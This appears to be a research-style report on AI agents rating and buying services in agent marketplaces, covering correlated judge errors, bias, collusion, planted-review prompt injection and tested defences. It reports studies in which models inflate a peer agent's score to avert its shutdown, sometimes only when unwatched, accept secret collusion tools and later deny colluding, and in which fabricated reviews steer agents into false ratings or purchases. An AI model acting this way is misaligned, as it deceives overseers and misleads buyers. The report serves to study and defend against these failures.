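| Correlation between errors | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers |
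|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 (different families in SynthAVE) | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.53 (same family in SynthAVE) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If a single rating is typically off by one star, the average of 100 independent ratings is typically off by 0.1 stars. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the average is typically off by 0.55 stars, so a service rated 4.4 may well be no better than one rated 4.1.

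*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, a rate that would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

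Standard methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tasks, but that comparison favours people because the human majority defined the right answer.

Real reviews could be more independent than these panels, because each buyer receives a separate delivery and agents report some things they can measure, such as the response time or the number of empty fields. Shared errors matter most where the agent has to use judgement, such as when deciding whether a plausible record is true. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, which limits the harm even if the remaining mistakes overlap more. On a task where Kohli's panel was 93% accurate, shared errors lowered its accuracy by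 about seven percentage points instead of 22.

However, the formula treats errors as accidental, and a seller can cause them deliberately. A seller who finds a fault that one popular model misses can expect many other reviewers to miss it too.

### Favouritism and leniency without collusion

Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. For the same reason, it underrated models more accurate than itself. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the seller's agent could therefore overlook the seller's mistakes even if it has no bias towards the seller.

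In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) looked for several kinds of bias. Twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Most gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did. Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. One model scored 0.39 points higher when its answers always appeared first than when the order was random, but no other model was given that position, so the cause could be something about that model.

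Despite these biases, the combined scores were informative. On a test with known answers, a model's average score from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores models gave themselves. Peer scores were less reliable for single answers. On the models' own questions, they had a correlation of 0.52 with one human checker's ratings. So AI reviewers may be better at ranking services over hundreds of jobs than at judging whether a single job was done well.

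Some models also scored much more strictly than others. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, because every model had scored every other. But in a market, reviewers rate only what they buy. If a strict reviewer typically gives one star less than a lenient one, two equally good services with one rating each can end up a star apart. A platform can correct for this by comparing each rating with the reviewer's own average, but only once the reviewer has rated enough services.

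Many models also score papers too generously. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and told them that it accepted fewer than a quarter of submissions. Human reviewers had given positive scores 43% of the time. Six of the models did so 85% to 99% of the time, even when the papers had not been manipulated. Three others did so only 6% to 14% of the time, but more than half of their scores were numbers that did not exist on the review form, so it is hard to tell how strict they were.

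Praise from an overly lenient reviewer is nearly uninformative. Suppose half of all services are good, and a reviewer approves all of the good ones and 88% of the bad ones. It approves 94% overall, and its approval raises the chance that a service is good only from 50% to 53%. Its rare complaints are far more informative, because in this example only bad services receive them. A scoring rule for lenient reviewers should therefore give complaints more weight, but this would also make false complaints more damaging.

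Even an unbiased reviewer needs some way to recognise good work, and a buyer's agent has no answer key for most of what it buys. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked four small models to rate answers that were known to be right or wrong. Correct answers scored at least four out of five only 73% of the time when the models didn't have the answer key, compared with 97.5% of the time when they did.

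### Raising another model's score to protect it

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported a more troubling kind of favouritism. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes how they tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in situations where obeying an order would shut down another AI.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* includes a scenario in which a model had to score another agent's work and write a report on it. A company policy document said that any agent scoring below a threshold, such as 80, would be shut down. The work deserved a lower score than that, so an honest score would lead to the other agent's shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the score. In some cases, the model did this only when it thought people were not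 watching.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer, and that the model learned about its relationship with the other agent from documents. But the researchers had written those documents, and the policy made the consequence of a low score unusually clear and severe. In a market, a seller with a bad rating usually loses some sales. If agents inflate ratings only when a shutdown is at stake, the effect on everyday reviews will be small. Inflated ratings could still matter on platforms that automatically expel sellers below a certain score, especially if the platforms tell reviewers about the rule.

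### Whether AI reviewers would collude

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models secret tools for coordinating with one other player in a game. They told the models that this was unfair to the other players, and the models could decline without penalty. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two refused every time they were told this, but accepted 49% to 100% of the time when the offer was worded neutrally. When the wording was neutral and the prompt didn't mention an observer, four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, accepted both tools at least some of the time.

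The experimenters suggested colluding, and the models were playing competitive games rather than rating purchases. The results therefore show how agents might respond to a dishonest seller's proposal, not how often they would conspire on their own. An honest owner can also reduce the risk, since acceptance among the larger models in the main test fell to 16% or less when the offer raised ethical concerns.

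Asking agents afterwards whether they colluded would be a poor check. When the newer models had to report whether they had agreed to collude, three of the four sometimes denied it. Nearly all of these denials came when the observer could not look up the record. Where platforms can see messages and payments, they should rely on those instead.

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated scientific conferences at which authors review each other's papers, a setting closer to a market for ratings. A reviewer could give an ally's paper the top score or mark a rival's paper down, which correspond to ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing. For every 1% of reviews that were false, high scores for allies changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while low scores for rivals changed 0.7%. But the low scores reduced the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while the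 high scores barely affected it.

A group of colluders also has more reason to attack outsiders than a lone reviewer does. When a rival's paper drops out, the paper that takes its place probably isn't the attacker's. A ring of *k* authors who each have the same number of papers in contention is *k* times as likely to benefit as one author alone, at the same risk to the member who wrote the false review. Collusion would likewise weaken the protection that Amazon sellers seem to have against attacks by rivals, since a ring that included most of the competitors would keep most of the diverted sales.

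Simple programs made the decisions in most of the simulated conferences, but language models made them in 90 smaller ones. The researchers put some of these models in rings of five, told them to maximise the ring's acceptances and gave them the option of marking rivals down.

| Share of opportunities to mark a rival down that reviewers took | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring's joint goal | 75% | 12% |
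| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, own papers only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, ring's joint goal | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, own papers only | 26% | 15% |

In the rows marked "own papers only", the researchers told ring members to care only about their own acceptances. The members then had no more reason than anyone else to attack outsiders, but they still did so more often. A simple program with the same goal did not attack outsiders more often. The researchers set up the ring and allowed attacks, but they did not ask for some of the hostility to outsiders. That is a concern for any platform where agents from one company or alliance rate its competitors, even if their owners never tell them to be unfair.

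### When one review leads to others

Prompt injection can affect AI reviewers as well as AI buyers if the reviewers read earlier reviews before writing their own. An attacker could then write a single review that gets honest agents to repeat its claims under their own names.

Milder influence is already a problem. In another part of their study, Guerra and colleagues had small models answer a question, then answer it again after reading statements attributed to six people. When all six statements gave the same wrong answer, the models' estimated support for that answer averaged 33%, compared with 14% when they answered again without the statements. Six correct statements had a smaller effect, lowering support for the wrong answer to 9%.

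Other people's statements also changed how six AI judges rated an unchanged answer. One judge tended to give higher ratings when the statements were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Four did the opposite, and the sixth judge's ratings hardly changed. A platform can't correct for this influence with one standard adjustment, because it shifts different models' ratings in different directions.

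In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in a working imitation of an online shop. In one test, a user asked an agent to review a product using recent customer comments, one of which an attacker had planted. The attack succeeded if the agent posted a low rating or negative review based on that comment's false claims. In a separate test, the attacker tried to bias the agent's assessment of a product.

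| Agent software and model | Posted a false negative review | Gave a biased assessment |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 38.9% | 100% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 5.6% | 100% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3% | 75.0% |

Each figure comes from 36 runs, so the 5.6% represents two successes. The difference between the two GPT-5 rows suggests that the software around a model matters as much as the model. BrowserUse with GPT-5 failed to complete the user's task as intended in 81% of the runs, so its low figure doesn't mean that it wrote good reviews.

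The agents in this test had not used the product, and the user had told them to rely on other people's comments. An agent that has just received a file and counted its empty fields has its own evidence, so it may be harder to mislead. The false reviews were also all negative, and it is an open question whether a planted review can as easily make an agent post false praise after a bad purchase.

Such an attack would still be worth trying, because it avoids most of the costs of fake reviewers. Seven one-star ratings would pull a 4.5-star service with 40 ratings below four stars. At the table's average success rate of 41%, the attacker needs about 17 agents to read the planted review before writing their own to get those seven ratings. At 5.6%, it needs 126. These agents have separate owners, real purchases and good records, so a Sybil filter won't flag them. Their reviews also repeat the false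 claim, and later readers may mistake the copies for independent reports.

### Which remedies address which problem

The most direct defence against conformity and planted reviews is for each reviewer to write its report before seeing the others. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges could first rate an answer without the surrounding discussion, then indicate whether the discussion changes the rating. This is harder in shopping because a buyer's agent has usually read the reviews to choose the product. The owner could instead give the order and the delivered work to a new copy of the model that has not seen any reviews. This requires a second run of the model, and a seller could still hide an instruction in the delivered file.

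On a public blockchain, reviewers can read ratings as soon as others post them. A platform could have each reviewer first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its rating, then reveal the rating after a deadline. Reviewers could then not copy an earlier rating or change their own. But colluders could still agree on their ratings in private, and models with the same blind spot would make the same mistake.

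Hiding identities prevents a famous name from influencing the score. It works best when the agent that rates the work is not the one that bought it, since the buyer knows the seller. Margalit and colleagues caution that models may still recognise their own style, and a colluding seller can add an agreed phrase to its work. The platform should keep its own record of who rated whom, because it can't detect favouritism between allies without one.

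Random assignment is the strongest of these remedies against collusion, provided that there are many reviewers. In a simulated pool of 10,000 with four reviewers per paper, Li and colleagues found that a ring of 20 got only 0.243% of its papers accepted through false praise. When the conference granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally's paper, that rose to 71%. The reason is that each of an author's *m* allies can make a request. If the conference grants each one with probability *g*, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least

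1 − (1 − *g*)^*m*,

regardless of the size of the pool. With 19 allies and *g* at 10%, this is already 86%.

In an ordinary market, reviewers choose what to buy, which is like granting every request to review a particular seller. Random assignment would require the platform to pay randomly chosen agents to make test purchases. That is affordable for one-cent services, but the pool of reviewers may be too small. About 31 reviewers remain on BNB Smart Chain after removing those flagged as Sybils in the ERC-8004 study. If five of them were a seller's allies, a random draw of four reviewers would include at least one ally just over half the time. With five allies in a pool of 10,000, this would happen only 0.2% of the time.

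Using reviewers from several developers only partly reduces the problem of shared errors. In the SynthAVE data, replacing 100 judges from one family with 100 from different families would raise the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 2.9. Kohli found an even smaller difference between families, and in each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full nine-model panel was.

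Using a variety of models has other advantages. In the games that Zeng and Rudzicz studied, two partners could collude only if both agreed, so one model that refused could block many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 3% to 30% of its acceptances led to an alliance, because it often chose a partner that refused. An attacker who plants a review also has to make it work on several kinds of agent, and the attack's success rates on them can be as far apart as 5.6% and 61.1%.

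To reduce shared errors, a platform probably needs a different kind of evidence. A program can count missing fields, a person can examine a sample, and test purchases with known faults can show which reviewers notice them. The Colombian law results suggest that such tests could be valuable, since at least one model nearly always had the right answer but the majority vote failed to select it. A platform could use the test results to give reviewers more weight on the tasks they do well. It would need to keep changing the tests, though, or reviewers could learn to recognise them.

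### A field test of agents' ratings

A platform could measure all this by setting up services of known quality. Some would work properly, and others would return empty fields, respond slowly or invent plausible records. Agents from several developers would buy from them as part of ordinary tasks, without knowing which were tests, and then rate them. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 items. Two hundred services with 20 ratings each would require 4,000 purchases, or $40 at one cent per purchase, plus the cost of running the agents.

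Researchers could randomly choose which agents see earlier reviews, the seller's identity or a warning that low scores lead to removal. Comparing the resulting ratings with the known quality would distinguish conformity, favouritism and protective scoring from honest mistakes. To detect unprompted collusion, they would need to follow agents that deal with each other repeatedly over months and look for pairs that rate each other above their measured quality.

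The results should be reported separately for each kind of fault. If reviewers' errors correlated at 0.05 for empty fields and 0.5 for invented records, a large crowd of agents would be as informative as at most 20 independent reviewers about empty fields and at most two about invented records. The platform could then trust the crowd about empty fields and spend its money on checking for invented records.

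## Can AI readers be steered by ratings and reviews?

Even an honest score that is expensive to fake can fail to protect a buyer whose agent misreads it. Experiments since 2025 have found agents ignoring clear warnings, treating trivial differences in star ratings as decisive, and letting one alarming review outweigh a long good record.

### What a tenth of a star is worth

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation shop that showed eight products per page in two rows. The products came from eight Amazon categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, the researchers made 500 random versions of the page by shuffling the products' positions, assigning badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and varying prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. An agent with a general request for a good product then put one in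 the cart. Because the researchers set these features at random, they could separate the features' effects from the appeal of the products.

They fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product an appeal,

*U* = *b* × rating + terms for price, number of reviews, position, badges and the product itself,

and makes the chance of choosing a product proportional to e^*U*. An extra *x* stars therefore multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^(*b* × *x*). The estimate of *b* for Claude Sonnet 4 is 4.913 per star, so a rise of 0.1 stars multiplies the odds by e^0.4913, or 1.63.

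| Model | *b* (per star) | Odds multiplied by, for 0.1 stars | A 10% chance becomes | Price rise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.913 | 1.63 | 15.4% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.300 | 2.29 | 20.3% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.388 | 1.71 | 16.0% | 28% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a false rating might earn from AI shoppers. If the $25 Amazon product, for which a fake review costs about $19.40 and an extra sale earns $8, has 100 ratings averaging 4.4, twenty fake five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.5 and cost $388. If agents chose the product 10% of the time before, the seller would recover the money after about 470 shopping trips by agents on GPT-4.1, or about 900 by agents on Claude Sonnet 4. The seller would probably need fewer trips than this, because agents also favor products with more reviews. Doubling the number of reviews multiplied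 the odds that an agent chose a product by 1.3 to 1.7, depending on the model.

A difference of 0.1 stars rarely deserves so much weight. If single ratings are typically off by one star, the average ratings of two equally good products with 100 independent ratings each will differ by at least 0.1 stars about half the time.

In a separate test, one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones. GPT-4o chose a lower-rated listing 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29% and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did.

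A platform can favour a seller without changing the seller's rating, because it also controls badges and page positions, which influence what AI agents choose. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%. For two of the three models, the badge had a larger effect than an extra 0.1 stars, and for GPT-4.1 the effects were about the same. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling agents to ignore position barely reduced this effect.

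### A small lead can act like a switch

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between two products from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices at most 50% apart. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. The largest effect was 81 points, for o4-mini. The three exceptions were small, cheap models. GPT-4.1 Nano, for instance, nearly always chose the product shown first. Among thirty people who chose between the same pairs, the effect was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

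Widening the gap in ratings had little further effect, so Cherep and colleagues describe the response as nearly binary. An attacker could therefore gain almost as much by narrowly overtaking a rival as by beating it by a wide margin. Human shoppers seem to respond more gradually. The same paper cites a field experiment at the retailer Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%, though the results can't be compared directly because Wayfair is a real shop with many more products.

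When the two ratings were equal, price mattered much more to most models, and being cheaper raised a product's chance of selection by at least 50 percentage points for 12 of the 17. When prices were equal too, a line such as "This product is a best seller!" moved the choices of 14 models by about 10 to 60 percentage points. The agents seem to rely on ratings first and then on price, though promotional text swayed many of them even when prices differed. If inflated scores leave every seller at 95 out of 100, agents may therefore choose based on price and on text that the sellers write themselves.

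Relying on ratings is sensible when they are accurate, but an agent may rely on four ratings from unknown wallets just as it would on 4,000 from verified customers.

### Agent Bazaar: accurate scores, imperfect buyers

In both choice experiments, the researchers set or selected the ratings. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), the ratings arise from trade between agents. The simulation includes a used-car market that runs for 50 rounds, with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all run by language models. One cheat controls up to nine of the seller identities and gives each its own writing style. Its cars are all in poor condition and each worth $5,000 to a buyer, but it advertises them as being in better condition.

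In each round, a buyer sees up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation. It also sees its last ten purchases and may buy one car or none. The market disguises sellers' names, so a buyer can't simply avoid someone who cheated it before.

The buyers also write the reviews. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and upvotes the seller, downvotes it or abstains, depending on how well the description matched. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When the reputation of one of the cheat's identities drops below 0.3, the cheat replaces that identity with a new one that starts at 0.8.

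The experiment tests whitewashing and how well buyers use a score based on real purchases. It doesn't test ballot stuffing or bad-mouthing, because nobody forged votes.

The reputation scores separated honest sellers from the cheat. With buyers on Gemini 3 Flash, honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the cheat's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this gap systematically. The team ran each condition three times with buyers on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the cheat had three identities, it took less than 5% of revenue with every buyer model. When it had nine, it took 10% to 17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers lost more to it than the Gemini buyers did.

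The cheat ran three quarters of the sellers, but buyers gave it far less business than they would have by choosing at random. With nine identities, each honest seller earned roughly 15 to 27 times as much as each of the cheat's identities. But buyers were safer partly because they bought less. Bids fell from about ten a round with three dishonest identities to six with nine, so honest sellers lost trade as well.

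Even a few mistakes were expensive. At the lowest typical price, $42,500, a buyer gains $7,500 on a car in mint condition but loses $37,500 on a poor one, which is as much as five good purchases gain.

An ordinary program could have used the scores more consistently, for example by hiding every seller below 0.7. If a new identity's starting score of 0.8 counts as eight upvotes in ten, a cheat can deceive at least six buyers before the score drops below 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.7, the identity could be hidden after as few as two. The cheat could respond by changing identities sooner, since new ones are free and start with a good score. A cut-off above 0.8 would prevent this but also shut out honest newcomers, a familiar problem when new identities are easy to create.

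### Steering agents with the text of reviews

In 2025, Microsoft tested AI agents in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. According to the identity-verification company Sumsub (2025), 100 buying agents dealt with 300 selling agents, and the malicious sellers' tactics included fake reviews, appeals to authority and prompt injection. GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-20b sent all their payments to malicious sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the manipulation. These headline results don't isolate the effect of the fake reviews.

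The buyers also tended to accept the first adequate offer. ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025) quotes press coverage that put the advantage of a fast reply at 10 to 30 times that of better quality. An agent that accepts the first adequate offer doesn't compare sellers' ratings, so a better record can't help a seller who replies later.

Two studies from November 2026 looked at review text specifically. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested fabricated reviews that read like ordinary customers' reports and contained no instructions to the agent. Agents answered 500 requests for travel services, such as taxis and cooking classes, after reading a page of reviews. A quarter of the reviews on each page were fabricated to promote a fictitious provider.

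With no fabricated reviews, agents recommended the fictitious provider 0.7% of the time. Fabricated reviews that simply praised it raised the rate to 6.8%, and ones that included false safety claims about its competitors raised it to 60.4% in the runs used for this comparison. The rate with false safety claims varied widely across the six models.

| Model | Requests on which false safety claims succeeded |
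|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% |

In most of the successful attacks, the agent rejected the honest providers as unsafe and recommended what was left. That would have been the right response to a genuine warning, so developers can't simply train agents not to do it. Two commercial filters for prompt injection let most of the attack reviews through because they contained no hidden instructions. The attack also worked on four browser agents that people can already use, succeeding in 20% to 100% of the 20 trials run on each.

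The number of false reviews made little difference. On a page of 120 reviews, four false ones succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78%. These agents did not average what they read, so they lacked the protection that averaging gives a numerical score against a few false ratings.

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, found that volume does matter when the added text is praise. They collected 2,085 products and about 131,000 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao, then had GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-122B rank the products in each category. Next they added a sentence of uninformative praise to some of the last-place product's reviews. The product rose in the ranking, and rose further as more of its reviews contained such a sentence.

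Invented claims about the product's features also raised its ranking. When every review contained one, the last-placed product rose 40 places with GPT-5.5 and 44 with Qwen, in categories that averaged about 52 products. When a fifth of the reviews did, it rose 13 and 18 places. The smaller figures are more relevant to an established product, because an attacker can't edit other customers' reviews. The larger ones are realistic for a new service whose seller wrote all the reviews.

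The two studies probably differ on how much volume matters because one used false safety warnings and the other used false praise. An agent can rule out a provider after believing a single warning, but it needs to see much more praise before it ranks one product above dozens of others.

The same month, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reported on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The study tested a fake deal rather than a fake rating, but the result suggests that many agents don't check whether an offer is plausible.

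An agent can also end up in a fake shop, where the fraudster can write all the reviews. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi in which risky sites, including imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reports that shopping agents often can't tell copied shops from real ones. An agent therefore has to check the shop before it considers the ratings.

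### Defences and their measured effects

Researchers have tested several ways to make AI readers harder to steer. The effects range from almost nothing to nearly complete protection, but each study measured a different kind of harm.

| Defence | Models | Measure | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical instructions (Karten and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | Cheat's share of revenue, six identities | – | about 30% lower |
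| General warning (Hou and colleagues) | GPT-5.5; Qwen3.5-122B | Places gained through invented claims | 40; 44 | 37; 39 |
| Rule requiring corroboration (Zendel and colleagues) | Grok 4.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Success of false safety claims | 68.4% | 3.6% |
| Training on market episodes (Karten and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5 9B | Cheat's identities detected | 88% | 92% |
| Merging repeated claims (Hou and colleagues) | GPT-5.5; Qwen3.5-122B | Places gained through invented claims | 40; 44 | 14; 16 |

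Agent Bazaar warned its sceptical buyers that some sellers misrepresent their cars, gave them typical prices for each level of quality, and instructed them to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. The buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even and traded about as much as before.

The corroboration rule is much narrower. Under it, the agent treats a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts behind it closely resemble each other. The agent may mention the claim but needs independent support before rejecting a provider on safety grounds. With the rule, agents mentioned the false claim in 98% of their answers but rejected an honest provider in only 4%, down from 91%. The rule may work so well because it governs the decision the attack targets, while a general warning leaves the agent to work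 out what to distrust.

Zendel and colleagues tested the rule only against an attacker who did not adapt. An attacker who knew the rule could make the same claim from many accounts that look unrelated. The agent would have trouble detecting this from the text alone, so it would need data from the rating system on which reviewers share a funder or have paid for the service.

The rule also delays genuine warnings. If 2% of customers would report a real hazard, there is a 55% chance that at least one of 40 reviews mentions it, but only a 19% chance that at least two do. While waiting for a second report, an agent could check a licence or ask the provider. It could also rule out any alternative that the unverified review recommends, which would remove much of the reason to write a false warning.

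Users' stated preferences have strong but crude effects on AI agents. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, promotional lines lost nearly all their effect, and the agents relied on ratings and prices instead. Telling an agent to distrust ratings may likewise only make it vulnerable to manipulation through another signal.

Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer in simulated used-car markets, and they added more dishonest identities as it improved. After training, it missed 8% of the cheat's identities, down from 12%. The true improvement may be larger, because the markets became harder during training. But the trained buyer still bought from the cheat's identities at a rate of 11%, and it was cautious with everyone, buying from honest sellers at a rate of only 17% to 33%. It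 also trained against opponents that did not learn, while a real fraudster would change tactics when the old ones stopped working.

**Merging repeated claims.** Hou and colleagues use a language model to extract concrete claims from the reviews, such as "the battery lasts two days", and discard empty praise. They then merge claims that mean the same thing, so that a hundred repetitions count as much as one. When empty praise was added to every review, the last-placed product rose only two places. Invented claims still raised it 14 to 16 places, because the method doesn't check whether claims are true. The benefit was smaller in the more realistic case, where a fifth of the reviews contained invented claims. The product rose 10 places instead of 13 with GPT-5.5, and 12 instead of 18 with Qwen.

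The method also discards how many customers made each claim, so a service that fails one customer in a hundred can end up with the same list of claims as one that fails half of them. Merging could also help an attacker who bad-mouths a rival, because one false complaint would count as much as a thousand honest compliments. A better version would count how many independent paying customers made each claim and limit the weight of any group that shares a funder.

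Merging added about three seconds and 63,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to each request. At $1 per million tokens, the added tokens would cost about six cents, six times a typical x402 payment. A platform could spread this cost by preparing one summary per service and sharing it among all buyers.

In most shopping agents, the model that reads the reviews also places the order. A developer could instead separate these jobs. One model, unable to buy anything, would read the reviews and fill in a fixed form with details such as the number of verified buyers who reported missing data. A second model or an ordinary program would use the forms to choose a product and place the order within a spending limit, without seeing the reviews.

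A hidden instruction then could not directly affect the payment. Merging provides part of this separation, since the model that ranks the products sees extracted claims instead of the reviews. The remaining rise of 14 to 16 places shows the limit of this approach, because false claims can be extracted as easily as true ones. None of these studies measured a full separation. The spending limit would still cap the loss from any single purchase, even if the agent believed a false claim.

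### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models do better in some comparisons but not in others. GPT-4.1 spotted the listing with the extra 0.1 stars far more often than GPT-4o did, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted manipulation that completely fooled GPT-4o. But a higher rating moved GPT-5's choices by 62 points, compared with 43 for GPT-4.1. When ratings and prices were equal, promotional lines moved GPT-5's choices by 53 points, almost as much as the 57 for GPT-4.1. Invented claims lifted a product from last place nearly as far with GPT-5.5, an even newer model, as with Qwen.

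No single developer's models do best in every test. Claude models had the best results in Magentic Marketplace, in Manic's test and against fabricated reviews, but in Agent Bazaar, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more to the cheat than those running on Gemini 3 Flash.

Model size is also a poor predictor of the combined score that Karten and colleagues gave to 20 models. Their trained 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.79, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 at 0.38. But only one of the score's four parts measures resistance to fraud, while the others measure price stability, market survival and profit.

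Shopping agents may not run on the best model available. *Can AI shopping agents be trusted?*, from the security company F-Secure, describes a test agent whose developer chose Claude Haiku over newer and more expensive models, expecting that real operators would also cut costs. In that case, a good rule could matter more than a better model. When Zendel and colleagues tested the corroboration rule on three services, false safety claims succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 53% of the time without the rule and 1.3% with it.

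To settle the question, researchers would need to test successive models from the same developers, both cheap and expensive, in one market with the same sellers and prices. Some sellers should have accurate scores and others forged ones. The test should include both genuine and false warnings, because otherwise an agent that ignores every warning would look perfectly resistant. Each model should also run with and without the defences, to show whether upgrading the model still helps when a good rule is in place.

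Tests should let attackers see the defences and revise their reviews. If Claude Opus made a ninth of the trips in Manic's test, it refused the fake deal 684 times in a row, which would put its true failure rate on that deal below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But an attacker can try many versions of a false review. If each new version has a 2% chance of working on a model, at least one of 50 will work 64% of the time, and the attacker can then use it against every agent that runs on that model. Researchers should therefore report the success rate of the most effective version as well as the average. Better models would be solving the problem if the most effective version's success rate kept falling from one generation to the next, in both cheap and expensive models, and agents still heeded genuine warnings.
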